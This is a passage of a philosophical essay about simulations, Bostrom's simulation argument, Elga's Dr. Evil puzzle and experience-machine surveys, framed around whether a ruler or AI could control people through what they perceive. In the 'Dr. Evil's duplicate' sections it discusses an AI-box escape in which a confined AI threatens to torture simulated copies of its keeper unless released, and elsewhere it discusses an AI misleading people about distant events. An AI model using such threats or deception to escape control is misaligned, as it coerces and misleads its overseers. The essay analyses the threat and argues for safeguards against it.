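Chalmers developed the argument in his 2022 book *Reality+*, where he relied more on structuralism, the view that physics describes only how things relate and interact. On this view, anything that does everything a photon does is a photon, even if it is made of bits.

The philosopher Terry Horgan objects that captives would still be wrong about space. In his view, people are directly acquainted with spatial properties such as distance, so the word "distance" can't refer to just whatever causes their experiences of it. A captive sees a table two metres away, but nothing in the computer is two metres from anything else in the way she perceives.

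Chalmers replies in *The Simulation Hypothesis* by comparing space with colour. An apple looks as if a simple quality of redness covered its skin. Science found no such quality, but apples are still red. Similarly, space looks like a fixed container that is the same for everyone, but relativity showed that it isn't. Chalmers points out that the basketball player Michael Jordan is still over six feet tall. If people have real heights despite relativity, they could also have them if we discovered that space rests on computation.

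Horgan accepts a similar account of colour but not of space. Chalmers probably has the better argument, since physicists already take seriously the idea that space arises from something non-spatial, and it would be odd if confirming this showed that nobody had ever been tall. Still, a simulation would be a more drastic case than relativity. Two simulated atoms that touch might correspond to records in machines on different continents. Someone who thinks touching requires more than the right pattern of cause and effect won't accept that the atoms touch, and Chalmers can't prove that they do.

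Another objection is that the captives' beliefs, though true, are less well grounded than other people's. Lloyd (2008), in *Una crítica al ensayo de David Chalmers “La Matrix como metafísica”*, argues that people inside and outside the Matrix are playing different "language games", the practices that give words their meaning. A chess player can truthfully say that a bishop has captured a knight, but only within the game. According to Lloyd, Neo's belief that he has hair is true only within the Matrix.

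Lloyd also thinks Chalmers's account has a problem when people move between the two worlds, a case Chalmers mostly sets aside. Once Neo is on the rebels' ship, he has good reason to say he never really had hair, although according to Chalmers he was right when he said in the Matrix that he did. But for someone who never leaves, the qualification "within the Matrix" adds little, because her hair in the Matrix is the only hair she could be talking about. If we are in a simulation, the same qualification applies to everything we have ever said.

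The simulated world and the world outside it are unequal, even if neither is truer than the other. Schwitzgebel (2017), in *Kant Meets Cyberpunk*, points out that the simulated world depends on the computer, but not the reverse. If the computer loses power, the simulated world ends, whereas nothing that happens in the simulation can end the world outside unless someone has made special arrangements. A captive could be right about every chair in her house and still depend on whoever keeps the computer running for those chairs to exist.

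### Yesterday's arrival

Chalmers's argument covers people who have always lived in a simulation of an entire world. If either condition fails, some of their beliefs will be false. Suppose Chalmers was connected to a simulation only yesterday and now seems to be in a Las Vegas casino. Because he has spent his life in the outside world, he means the city in Nevada when he thinks "Las Vegas", and he is wrong to think he is there, since he is in a laboratory in Tucson. But he is still right that he was born in Sydney and that there is water in the oceans.

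The reverse happens to someone whom the machines created yesterday, with memories, and placed in a new simulation. She has true beliefs about the room she is in, but her beliefs about her childhood are false because she never had one.

Chalmers says that people's idea of reality is anchored to the world where they have lived most of their lives. Taken literally, this would mean that a woman whom the machines captured at 30 would be wrong about her house until she turned 60 and right about it afterwards. Since nothing else changes when she turns 60, the shift is presumably gradual, and the meaning of her word for the sofa she bought last year would change before the meaning of her word for the street where she grew up.

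Whatever the exact timing, a ruler who moved a population into a simulation would deceive the first generation in the ordinary sense. Their grandchildren, born inside, would have mostly true beliefs about their surroundings, including the houses and streets, so they would have even less to unlearn than people born under La Boétie's tyrants.

### A world that stops at the city limits

Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, imagines a simulation that contains only one city. The city is at least a hundred years old, and its people have real conversations. Anyone who looks past its edge sees a false screen, and anyone who travels past it stops existing, then reappears with false memories of a trip. All news from elsewhere is fake, and so is the childhood of anyone who thinks they grew up somewhere else.

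The inhabitants of this city would have true beliefs about their own kitchens but false beliefs about most of the planet. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, agrees but doubts that anyone could build such a city, because something would have to generate the false memories. If he comes home to New York with detailed memories of San Francisco, something must have modelled San Francisco in detail. If he spends an hour on a video call with Schwitzgebel in California, something must have produced Schwitzgebel's half of the conversation. Add webcams, relatives abroad and everyone else's travels, and the simulators may end up simulating most of the Earth. He concedes that they could manage something tiny and brief, such as a person waking up who hasn't yet thought about the outside world, but he doesn't think the method would work for even one ordinary day.

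Schwitzgebel answers that the simulation doesn't have to be perfect. If inhabitants noticed an inconsistency, the simulators could repair it and rewrite their memories. Often nobody checks. For a few dozen people listening to a philosophy talk, the simulators would need to simulate only a room and, if somebody took out a phone, a few minutes of plausible sports results.

Chalmers's reply is more convincing the better people know what the simulators are faking. A brother whom someone has known for forty years would be very hard to fake without something close to a simulation of him, but a flood in a country that nobody in the city has visited could be faked with a few pictures and a report. False beliefs about distant events are therefore the easiest to produce, and real governments have also found it easiest to lie about such events.

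Chalmers compares such a world to *The Truman Show*, a 1998 film about a man who doesn't know that his home town is a television set and his neighbours are actors. Truman's tables and chairs are real, but he is badly wrong about what lies beyond them. Chalmers thinks Truman's story should disturb people more than *The Matrix*, because Truman has far more false beliefs, although people usually find *The Matrix* more disturbing. He expects that people who discovered they had always lived in a matrix would soon get used to it, while those in Truman's position might go insane.

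### Friends with nobody inside

Truman's actors have minds, but a simulation might contain only one conscious person among millions of programs that talk and act like people. Her belief that she has friends would be false, however long she had lived there, because "friend" would still mean someone with a mind.

In *The Simulation Hypothesis, Social Knowledge, and a Meaningful Life*, Helton (2023) argues that structuralism can show that mugs and shrubs in a simulation are real, but not that the other people in it have minds. Anything that does what mugs do, such as hold tea, is a mug, but a friend has to feel something, and behaving like a friend doesn't guarantee that. Helton also suggests that simulators might have good reasons to leave out other minds, because doing so would take less computing and spare conscious beings from suffering.

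Chalmers largely agrees with Helton. He thinks a program that reproduced all the workings of a human brain would be conscious, though he isn't certain, and that one that reproduced only human behaviour might not be. They differ mainly over what would be bad about such a world. Helton emphasises losing knowledge of other people, while Chalmers thinks losing the people themselves would be much worse. He thinks that if someone's friends did have minds, not knowing it would leave that person only slightly worse off.

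In *The Matrix*, most of the people Neo meets are captives like him, so his beliefs about his friends are mostly true. A ruler might prefer to surround each captive with programs, though, because captives who talked only to programs could not mock their rulers together as Scott's peasants did. Such a ruler could not use Chalmers's argument as an excuse. If a woman confides in her sister, and the sister is a program that reports to the machines, the woman has a false belief about something she badly needs to know.

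### Editing the record

A simulator could also tamper with the past. Schwitzgebel mentions that the simulator could rewrite people's memories, or return the whole world to a saved point, change a few things and let it run again.

People in a simulated world can still be wrong about its past. Suppose police in a simulated city shoot forty protesters, and the simulator then deletes the photographs, the graves and everyone's memories of the shooting. The shooting still happened, so people who think the day was peaceful are wrong, just as the citizens in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* are wrong when they believe the old newspapers that the Party has rewritten.

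Now suppose that the simulator resets the city to that morning and keeps the police in their barracks. The forty protesters go home for dinner. It is much less clear that anyone now believes anything false, since the records match the only history that led to the present. People don't know about the earlier version, and no investigation inside the city could uncover it. This would suit a ruler better than a cover-up because it leaves no evidence to hide.

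### Who is in charge

Susan Schneider, another critic of *Reality+*, objects that a superintelligent AI might build a simulation partly to deceive the people in it. Chalmers replies that he was arguing against the fear that we are wrong about almost everything, and that his argument allows for deception about particular matters. Deceiving people about one such matter may be enough to rule them.

Morpheus tells Neo that the Matrix hides the truth "that you are a slave", and Chalmers's argument doesn't make that less true. Chalmers accepts that if the creators interfere, the inhabitants may have much less control over events than they think. He adds that people in an unsimulated world with an interfering god would be no better off. That is a fair reply to a sceptic who asks only whether objects such as chairs are real, but it won't reassure anyone worried about power, because an interfering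 god would also be a ruler.

Whether the machines deceive people about this depends on what those people believe. Chalmers says that people in a matrix would be ignorant of a lot but wouldn't have many false beliefs. A farmer who has never wondered who made or runs the world has no false belief about it. But a voter who thinks that elections decide who governs her city is wrong if the machines pick the winners, even if her family has lived in the simulation for generations. The philosopher James Pryor thinks political facts like these are what make the Matrix bad.

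Chalmers's view also implies that the machines' power over everything else is much more like force than deception. A government that lies about a gas leak has to keep faking the evidence. Machines in control of a lifelong simulation could release simulated gas. People would cough, sensors would detect the gas and hospitals would fill up. If Chalmers is right, the gas would be as real as anything else in that world, and people would stay at home because going out was dangerous. The machines could also lock every door, which would stop people whatever they believed.

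Complete control of perception therefore supports premise 2, that whoever controls what reaches people controls their picture of the world, but in a way that does little to help Harari's argument. The machines control people's picture of the world because they control the world those people live in. An AI that can only talk lacks this power, so it could tell people that there is gas but couldn't make them cough.

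An AI with partial control cannot use Chalmers's defence either. Someone who gets her news from the AI learned the word "strike" in the same world as everyone else, so if it tells her that the strike in the next town is over while the strikers are still out, she has an ordinary false belief. She is in Truman's position rather than Neo's, right about the table in front of her and wrong about events further away. On Chalmers's account, she is therefore more deceived about everyday matters than a lifelong captive of the machines, though she can discover the deception much more easily, by going to the next town.

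## When people cannot tell whether they are simulated

Someone who doubts an AI's report about a strike in the next town can go there and look. They can't check in the same way whether the whole world is a simulation, and Chalmers accepts that nobody can be certain it isn't. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that we may have good reason to think it is. If people can't settle the question, someone may be able to use their doubt to gain power over them.

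In his 2003 newspaper article *The Simulation Argument*, Bostrom called the human power plant in *The Matrix* ridiculous. In the scenario he takes seriously, a computer simulates people's brains along with their surroundings, so the simulators don't have to capture, feed or guard anyone's body.

### Bostrom's three alternatives

In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) suggests that a far more advanced civilisation, which he calls "posthuman", might run ancestor-simulations, each covering the mental lives of everyone in a history like ours. He assumes 100 billion people living 50 years each, with brains that perform between 10^14 and 10^17 operations a second, which gives a total of between 10^33 and 10^36 operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet could perform about 10^42 operations a second, so one ancestor-simulation would take it at most about a millionth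 of a second. Simulating the surroundings would add little, because the computer would need to fill in details only when somebody looked.

Let *f* be the fraction of civilisations at our level that survive to become posthuman, and *N* the average number of ancestor-simulations that a posthuman civilisation runs. Each simulation contains about as many people as a real history, so for every real person there are *f* × *N* simulated ones. The fraction of all people with experiences like ours who are simulated is therefore

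*f* × *N* / (*f* × *N* + 1).

Suppose that only one civilisation in 100 becomes posthuman, and that those that do run 10,000 simulations each on average. Then *f* × *N* is 100, and 100 out of every 101 people, or 99%, are simulated. Since a posthuman civilisation could run vastly more than 10,000, Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things must be true:

1. Almost no civilisations at our level become posthuman.
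2. Almost no posthuman civilisations run many ancestor-simulations.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated.

The second alternative holds only if nearly every advanced civilisation enforced a ban on such simulations or lost interest in running them, because a few rich enthusiasts could run enough for simulated people to outnumber all the real ones.

Bostrom then moves from the fraction of people who are simulated to credence, which is how confident a person should be that they are simulated. Suppose that 99% of people carry a stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effect. Someone who has never been tested for it should be 99% confident of carrying it. Bostrom thinks the same reasoning applies to being simulated, as long as nothing in our experience shows which group we belong to. If 99% of people were simulated and everyone bet that they were, 99% would win.

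Bostrom does not conclude that we are simulated. In 2003 he thought it sensible to divide confidence roughly evenly among the three alternatives. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), he gives the third a "substantial probability" but avoids naming a figure.

In *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* (2020), the astronomer David Kipping puts the chance that we are simulated below 50%. He points out that nobody has shown that simulating people like us is possible. If there is an even chance that such simulations never exist, our chance of being in one cannot exceed one half, however many there might otherwise be. Kipping thinks the odds would rise sharply if people began running such simulations themselves. The philosopher Teruji Thomas disagrees, arguing in *Simulation expectation* (2024) that finding many simulations need not raise the odds at all, though he thinks on other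 grounds that we are probably simulated.

### Consciousness and evidence

Like Chalmers, Bostrom assumes that a computer would be conscious if it reproduced the workings of a human brain in enough detail, perhaps down to individual synapses. If he is wrong, running simulations would not create any people, so anyone who is conscious could be sure they were not one of the simulators' programs.

*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) argues that even a perfect simulation of a mind is not a mind, just as a simulated kidney does not filter blood. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) replies that this is right about a film of a brain, but that a machine could also reproduce the causes and effects inside a brain. If these are what make a brain conscious, the machine would be conscious too. Filtering blood requires blood, but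 it is an open question whether thinking and feeling require any particular material. The philosophers Summers and Arvan argue that if consciousness is instead a basic feature of matter, perhaps we could be simulated only as brains in vats. We would then be unlikely to be simulated, because Bostrom's argument relies on a large number of simulated minds, which depends on minds taking few resources to run as software.

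Another objection is that the argument undermines its own evidence. Bostrom's estimates of computing power come from physics, which people learned by studying their world. If that world is simulated, its physics may differ from that of the world containing the computer. Bostrom replies that if we are simulated, the third alternative is true, and if we aren't, our physics is sound and the argument still holds.

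This reply defends the claim that at least one of the alternatives is true, but it helps less once someone concludes that she is probably simulated, because she then has less reason to trust the estimates that persuaded her. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls the argument selectively sceptical because it relies on what we have learned about computers but casts doubt on what we have learned about our own bodies. Thomas says his own version avoids this problem.

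Some physicists claim to have ruled simulation out. *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) argues that a complete physics would contain truths that no algorithm can derive, so no computer could reproduce our universe. A reply, *Provability vs. Execution* (2025), argues that such truths limit what people can prove, and would prevent a simulation only if nature had to solve an uncomputable problem to get from one moment to the next. Nobody has found a physical process that solves such a problem. Even if one exists, Bostrom's simulators would need to reproduce only the parts of the universe that people check.

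### What simulators could do to the people inside

Bostrom compares simulators to gods because they made the world, can watch everything in it, and can break its physical laws. Like Schwitzgebel's simulators, they could hide their mistakes by editing people's minds or rerunning events. They could also switch everything off, perhaps because the people inside had begun to use too much computing power. Bostrom advises against experiments to find out whether we are simulated, because simulators who wanted to study an ordinary civilisation might lose interest in one that had discovered the truth.

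In *How To Live In A Simulation*, the economist Robin Hanson (2001) asks how people should behave if they might be simulated. He imagines a simulated party that lasts one night, for the entertainment of one visitor from the future. If the visitor walks out into the city, the computer may erase the guests and create people in the street instead. Guests who knew this would try to stop anyone leaving. They would have no reason to save for retirement, or to help the poor in Ethiopia, which their simulation would not include. Hanson doesn't think we can know that we are at such a party, but he thinks even a small chance of being simulated should push us slightly towards living for today, being entertaining and keeping famous people happy, in case the simulators are playing them.

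Bostrom thinks these considerations are weak and partly cancel out. Simulators who enjoy drama would reward different behaviour from those who admire quiet virtue, and nobody knows which kind, if any, exists. He recommends living as you would anyway, which includes brushing your teeth and being kind.

Bostrom saw that doubt about being simulated could influence even people who aren't. If simulators might reward good behaviour, and nobody can be sure of living in the original world, everyone has a selfish reason to behave well, including people in the original world, whom no simulator can reward or punish. But this influence doesn't serve a ruler, because no one has told people what to do.

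### Dr. Evil's duplicate

In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), the philosopher Adam Elga imagines a villain, Dr. Evil, who sits in an impregnable base on the moon, ready to destroy the Earth. He receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which he knows never sends false or misleading messages. The Force tells him that it has created a duplicate of him and put the duplicate in a replica of the base. The duplicate's experiences match Dr. Evil's from moment to moment, so both are now reading the same message. If the duplicate doesn't surrender within ten minutes, the Force will torture him.

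The Force can't reach the real Dr. Evil, who doesn't care what happens to anyone else. But he has to work out whether he is the real Dr. Evil or the duplicate, and both remember growing up as a young evil mastermind. Elga compares him to a man locked in the boot of a car who knows that he will wake briefly at one o'clock and again at two, with no memory of the first waking. When he wakes at one, he can't work out the time from the fact that he remembers no earlier waking, because he would remember none at two either.

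It doesn't follow that Dr. Evil should think the two possibilities equally likely. To show that he should, Elga turns to a man called Al, whom researchers duplicate in his sleep. They also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, but they make the duplicate whatever the result. Al knows all this in advance. Elga makes three claims about what Al should believe when he wakes:

1. The chance that the coin landed heads is 10%.
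2. If he learned that he was Al, it would still be 10%.
3. If he learned that *either* the coin landed heads and he is Al, *or* it landed tails and he is the duplicate, it would still be 10%.

By claim 2, "heads and Al" is 10% of the combined probability of "heads and Al" and "tails and Al". By claim 3, it is also 10% of the combined probability of "heads and Al" and "tails and duplicate". So "tails and Al" and "tails and duplicate" are equally likely. Tails has a probability of 90%, so each of them has 45%. "Heads and Al" must then be 5%, because 5% is a tenth of 5% plus 45%. Heads has a probability of 10%, which leaves 5% for "heads and duplicate". Al's credence that he is Al is therefore 45% plus 5%, or one half.

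Claim 3 is the controversial one. Elga defends it with a case in which the researchers put one of the two into a coma. Al wakes if the coin lands heads, and the duplicate wakes if it lands tails. Whoever wakes knows that someone was bound to wake up feeling exactly as he does, so Elga concludes that waking gives him no evidence about the coin.

### Is one half justified?

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo object in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* (2021) that this reasoning is circular. Suppose Al would be 90% confident of being Al if both men woke up. In the coma case, he is Al only if the coin landed heads, so on waking he should raise his credence in heads from 10% to 50%. His credence stays at 10% only if he already thought he was equally likely to be either man, which is what Elga set out to prove. Azhar and colleagues still think one half is reasonable when nothing favours either possibility.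 They also agree that Dr. Evil should surrender if he fears torture more than he enjoys his plans.

Brian Weatherson rejects the figure in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005). He distinguishes risk, as in roulette, where people have good reason to assign a particular probability, from uncertainty, as in whether a war will break out, where they don't. He thinks the question of who one is involves uncertainty, so Al's credence should be a range, perhaps from 20% to 80% or even wider. He adds that dividing the probability equally is a problem if there are infinitely many duplicates, because each would have to get a probability of zero, and the zeros don't add up to one.

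He also notes that some philosophers think a person's evidence depends on his real situation as well as on how things seem to him. On their view, the real Dr. Evil may have evidence that the duplicate lacks, even though neither could tell which one he is by looking around.

These objections weaken Elga's proof more than they weaken the threat. Dr. Evil doesn't need to be exactly 50% sure that he is the duplicate to be afraid. If his credence spans a wide range and he wants above all to avoid the worst outcome, he will surrender.

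### More duplicates

Elga doesn't calculate how much Dr. Evil must fear torture before he should surrender, but here is a simple version. If he surrenders and is the real Dr. Evil, he loses his plan. If he refuses and is the duplicate, he is tortured. If he is equally likely to be either, he should surrender if he minds the torture more than losing the plan.

With *N* duplicates, *N* + 1 people are reading the message, and each should have a credence of *N*/(*N* + 1) that he is a duplicate. This is Bostrom's formula with *N* in place of *f* × *N*. If there are 99 duplicates, Dr. Evil should be 99% confident that he is one. He should then surrender even if losing his plan would be 98 times as bad for him as the torture.

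Elga is uneasy about this because the fate of the Earth could depend on a "brain race". Dr. Evil could protect himself in advance by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same state of mind as his own and each to be tortured if it *does* surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of brains, and Dr. Evil with millions.

In 2010 the researcher Stuart Armstrong described a version in which an AI makes the threat. The AI, confined to a sealed computer, tells its keeper that it is simulating many copies of him and will punish any copy that refuses to let it out. Vice's *The Superintelligent AI Says You're Just a Daydream* describes this kind of blackmail as an attempt to convince the keeper that he is almost certainly a simulation himself.

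### Would the keeper believe it?

Dr. Evil knows that the Force never lies, but the keeper can't be sure that the AI is honest, since an AI can claim to have made a million copies without making any. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), about a related puzzle on predicting people's choices, says that current technology is very far from being able to measure or compute a person's thoughts in advance. It adds that quantum physics rules out a perfect simulation even in principle. The exception is a digital person in artificial surroundings, whom a faster computer could easily copy and run ahead of time. People who already live in a computer would therefore have much more to fear from this threat than people made of flesh.

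An AI that knows its keeper only from typed messages would have to invent most of the memories it gives to simulated copies of him. Elga's principle applies only to people whose experiences are indistinguishable, so it would not cover copies whose memories differ from the keeper's. Bostrom's version also covers minds with different experiences, as long as they have no evidence of which ones are simulated. A keeper who accepts Bostrom's version can't dismiss rough copies so quickly.

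Even then, he has to believe that the copies exist. Elga's principle divides credence between people in the same possible world, so the keeper can't use it to work out how likely it is that his world contains any copies. If he thinks there is a 1% chance that the AI is telling the truth, his credence that he is a copy can't rise above 1%, however many copies the AI claims to have made. Kipping's limit of one half arises in the same way. At 1%, the keeper should release the AI only if he minds the punishment at least 99 times as much as the consequences of release, which could include the deaths of everyone he knows.

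### A policy of refusing

An AI that could copy its keeper exactly could also find out whether he would give in to a threat. If he would refuse, the AI would gain nothing by threatening him and would waste computing power by carrying out the threat. The more accurate the AI's copies are, the more reliably a firm policy of refusing should deter it.

But the policy protects only people who adopt it before the threat, and only against a threatener that knows about it. An AI might misjudge the keeper, or might adopt its own policy of threatening everyone, whatever they have resolved to do. Dr. Evil's position is worse, because the message tells him that the duplicate already exists, so deterrence has failed. If he is the duplicate, refusing means torture. Decision theorists disagree about whether it is rational to stick to the policy at that point, and few people could rely on themselves to do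 it. It would be safer to ensure that no single keeper can release the AI, so that frightening one of them would not free it.

### Coercion through doubt

If Dr. Evil surrenders, the Force has coerced him, since he acts to avoid something worse. The Force has complete physical control over the duplicate but none over the real Dr. Evil on the moon, who obeys only because he can't tell which of the two he is. Lazear's police officers similarly extend their reach by not revealing exactly where they are.

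This is coercion through perceived reality, and it doesn't require deception. Everything in the message is true, and Dr. Evil has no false belief about his situation, only a doubt that he can't resolve. Unlike an illusion, which fails once people discover it, this threat works only if its target knows about it.

Ruling people this way would be much harder than frightening them once, because a ruler needs people to obey every day. The Force needs only one surrender, and the AI in the sealed computer needs its keeper to open it only once. The duplicate's experiences have to match the original's for as long as the doubt is to last. A few replica rooms may be enough for ten minutes alone in a base, but over a year the Force would run into Dennett's problem of keeping up a fake world for someone who explores it.

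## Would people choose a pleasant illusion?

A fake world is hardest to maintain when the people inside it explore. A ruler would have much less to fake if people preferred not to look, or didn't mind what they found. Premise 5 says that many people would not leave a pleasant illusion, but in *The Matrix* only Cypher knowingly chooses one. Researchers have since put similar choices to a few thousand people, and two economists have observed what students do when given free access to the truth.

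### Cypher's bargain

In *The Matrix*, after nine years outside the simulation, Cypher agrees to betray Morpheus if the machines will put him back in. He wants to return as someone rich and important, perhaps an actor, with no memory of the real world. He meets Agent Smith in a simulated restaurant, where he enjoys a steak that he says he knows doesn't exist and concludes that "ignorance is bliss." He later kills three of his companions before another shoots him, and he never returns to the life he was promised.

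The murders make Cypher a villain, but they have no bearing on whether the illusion was worth choosing. That depends partly on his life outside it, where he lives on a cold ship, eats the same gruel at every meal and hides from machines that are trying to kill him. Someone with a comfortable life and people she loves might find the steak much easier to refuse. Cypher also doesn't mention the risk that the machines will break their deal. Once he had forgotten it, he couldn't object if they made him a beggar, because he wouldn't know they had promised him anything else.

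### Nozick's offer

The American philosopher Robert Nozick had already described a simpler version of the choice in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined an experience machine that could give its user any experience and make it feel real. She floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain and feels that she is writing a great novel or making a friend. She picks the experiences in advance, but once inside she doesn't know they are simulated.

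Nozick expected most readers to refuse, and he gave three reasons. First, people want to do things as well as feel that they are doing them. The Rotman Institute of Philosophy explains that, in his view, they want the experience of an action only because they first want to perform it. Second, they want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. Third, the machine confines them to a human-made world, so they cannot connect with anything deeper.

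Nozick was arguing against hedonism, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. A hedonist who refuses the machine seems to be making a mistake. Premise 5 depends on whether Nozick was right about what people would do, not on whether hedonism is true.

In Nozick's 1974 version of the thought experiment, the user leaves the experience machine every two years to choose her next experiences. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, Nozick made the choice permanent in *The Examined Life* (1989), and the user forgets making it. In that version, the machines come from "friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy", who offer them to everyone, so nobody has to stay outside to help others.

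The captives in *The Matrix* never get such an offer. The machines defeated humanity and keep people for their own purposes, so the captives have a reason to leave that Nozick's users don't. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore warns against using the film to understand the thought experiment. For the same reason, the thought experiment is a risky guide to how people would respond to a ruler. People who would accept a machine from friendly aliens might refuse one from a government, or from an AI that wanted something from them.

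### What people say they would do

Most people choose reality over a pleasant illusion, as Nozick expected, at least when they answer his own question. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports that 66 of 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students (84%) chose reality when given the 1974 version. In *Nozick's experience machine* (Hindriks and Douven, 2018), 71% did so when given a shorter version. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 77% of the 1,642 philosophers who answered the question in 2020 would not enter the machine, and 13% would.

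Their reasons are less clear. About a third of the students who refused did not accept some part of the story. Some worried, for example, that the machine would break down, although the question ruled this out. Others cited responsibilities to other people. And 9% of those who refused said it would be depressing to come out every two years, which is an objection to the interruptions rather than to the illusion. A ruler who offered a reliable machine, looked after people's dependants and never let anyone out would have met several of these objections.

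In a 2018 study, the philosopher Guido Löhr found that philosophers were only slightly more consistent than other people across different versions of the thought experiment. Of those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the others had ignored or embellished part of the story. One philosopher, for example, wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son."

Hindriks and Douven also offered people a pill that would give them the same kind of pleasure while they carried on with their lives, and 53% accepted. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this is a different choice, because someone who takes the pill still sees the world as it is, even though her feelings no longer fit it. The objection is right about Nozick's argument, but the result still matters to a ruler. It suggests that more people would willingly take the drug in Huxley's *Brave New World* than enter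 the pods in *The Matrix*, and the drug would not require anyone to simulate a world.

### Starting inside the machine

In 1994 Adam Kolber proposed asking instead whether people already on an experience machine would get off. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tried this with students in a study published in 2010. They imagined learning that their lives so far had been a simulation, and then decided whether to leave it. He gave each version of the question to 24 students.

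In one version, the student was really a prisoner in a maximum-security prison, and only 3 of the 24 chose to leave. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports this 13% figure without mentioning the prison, which makes the illusion sound more attractive than it was. But in another version the student was really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and half preferred to stay. When De Brigard said only that life outside was nothing like the life they knew, 59% chose to stay.

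De Brigard's explanation is status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for things as they are. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser first demonstrated it in controlled experiments in 1988. According to a replication by Xiao, Lam and colleagues, Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave people imaginary decisions in two forms. One form presented all the options equally, and in the other, one option was already in place. For example, people might inherit cash to invest, or inherit money already invested in a particular company. More people choose the company's shares when they already own them. If the same bias affects the choice here, people who refuse Nozick's machine may be attached to their present lives, whether or not those lives are real.

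De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds that some people may refuse a pleasant illusion simply because they dislike risk. He also points to Second Life, an online virtual world in which many users find meaning and fulfilment. These users are good evidence that people can value a simulated life. But they know that it is simulated and can log off, so they do not show that people would accept being deceived about where they are.

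Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about somebody else. In his scenario, a stranger called Boris has just learned that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his happiest experiences came from the machine. He must now choose the machine or reality for the rest of his life, and will forget having chosen. This time 55% of the students said the machine would be best for him.

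That is about 40 percentage points more than the 16% who would have entered Nozick's machine themselves. In a talk, *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) divides the difference into three steps. Rewording the question to remove distractions added 16 points. Asking about a stranger added 12, and saying that the stranger had already spent half his life in the machine added another 12. Weijers designed the last two changes to weaken people's preference for the status quo, so that preference may account for a little over half of the difference. The rest seems to come from Nozick's wording.

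### Habit or friends?

Basil Smith, another philosopher, suggested a more sympathetic explanation for why De Brigard's students chose to stay. A student who left for Monaco would be rich but would never again see anyone she knew, and refusing to give up her friends is not a bias. Smith ran his own survey with a more varied group of people in two countries, stressing that anyone who left would have to start life afresh, and 71% chose to stay.

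Weijers tested this explanation with American adults recruited online. He told 140 of them that each machine served one person, who would meet no real people in it but would enjoy convincing, improved versions of her favourite ones. He also said that life inside would be far more enjoyable and free of illness. When asked what would be best for themselves, 42% said they should enter. He told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines, and that they would never have contact with them again whether or not they entered one themselves. In this group, 68% said they should enter.

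This fits Smith's explanation well. Support for reality fell by nearly half when people's loved ones were no longer there, even though the machine could offer only imitations of them. It also means an illusion could spread. Each person who enters leaves the outside world a little emptier for everyone else, so a ruler who persuaded the first 42% might find the next group easier to persuade.

People who had felt depressed in the past week were more willing to enter, as were those interested in virtual reality. Weijers compared many traits without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of these links may be due to chance. The link with depression is plausible, though, because unhappy people have less to lose by entering. If it is real, it would give a ruler a reason to make life outside worse.

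The 42% is also much higher than the 16% among students a few years earlier, but the two figures are not evidence of a trend, because Weijers changed both the wording and the kind of people he asked. A majority could one day prefer the machine as virtual reality becomes familiar, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests.

### When the truth costs nothing

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected that Boris's machine was far more enjoyable than his real life. Someone could care about reality and still advise him to enter, just as someone who cares about honesty might lie to avoid years of misery. De Brigard's results fit this view, because many more students stayed in the machine when the alternative was prison than when it was life in Monaco.

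Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris had been equally happy in both places and would be equally happy whichever he chose. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said he should choose reality. Of the eight who favoured the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or thought life there would be safer or more pleasant.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the study badly flawed because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good, the answer a hedonist would want to give. Rowland replied that participants had to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. If participants had been indifferent, they would also have split about evenly between the two boxes, and they didn't.

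That reply is convincing, but the study has a bigger limitation. Boris gives up nothing by choosing reality, so anyone in his position who thinks reality might matter, even slightly, should choose it. The result therefore shows that most people give truth some weight, but not how much pleasure they would sacrifice for it. A ruler who offered a pleasant illusion would be relying on that amount being small.

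| Who is choosing | Alternative to the machine | Preferred the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Students, for themselves | Their present lives | 16% |
| American adults, for themselves | Their present lives | 42% |
| American adults, for themselves | Their present lives, without family or friends | 68% |
| Students, for Boris | A less enjoyable real life | 55% |
| Online volunteers, for Boris | An equally happy real life | 10% |
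| Students who imagine they are already inside | A millionaire's life in Monaco | 50% |
| Students who imagine they are already inside | A real life unlike the one they know | 59% |
| Students who imagine they are already inside | A maximum-security prison | 87% |

### What would they lose?

"Contact with reality" can mean several things, and most of the questions don't specify which of them the machine takes away. Suppose a chess player in a machine wins a tournament. Her opponents might be real people connected to the same machine, who tried their best to beat her. She has then beaten real players, wherever her body is, and if Chalmers is right, the chessboard is real too. Her opponents might instead be programs that lost on purpose. Or the machine might have dulled her judgement, so that she thinks she played brilliantly when she was making beginner's mistakes. The win could feel the same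 to her in all three cases.

People who imagine the first kind of machine have much less reason to refuse than those who imagine the third. Weijers told the American adults that they would be alone, but De Brigard's students had to guess whether their parents and friends were fellow captives or programs, and so whether staying meant keeping real relationships or imitations.

De Brigard's students may also have sensibly inferred that life outside the machine could be worse. If someone learns that a machine built to please her has given her a life that still includes toothache and rent, she has reason to worry about the alternative. She might stay because she expects reality to be much worse, without being biased or indifferent to truth.

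### Free access to the uncensored internet

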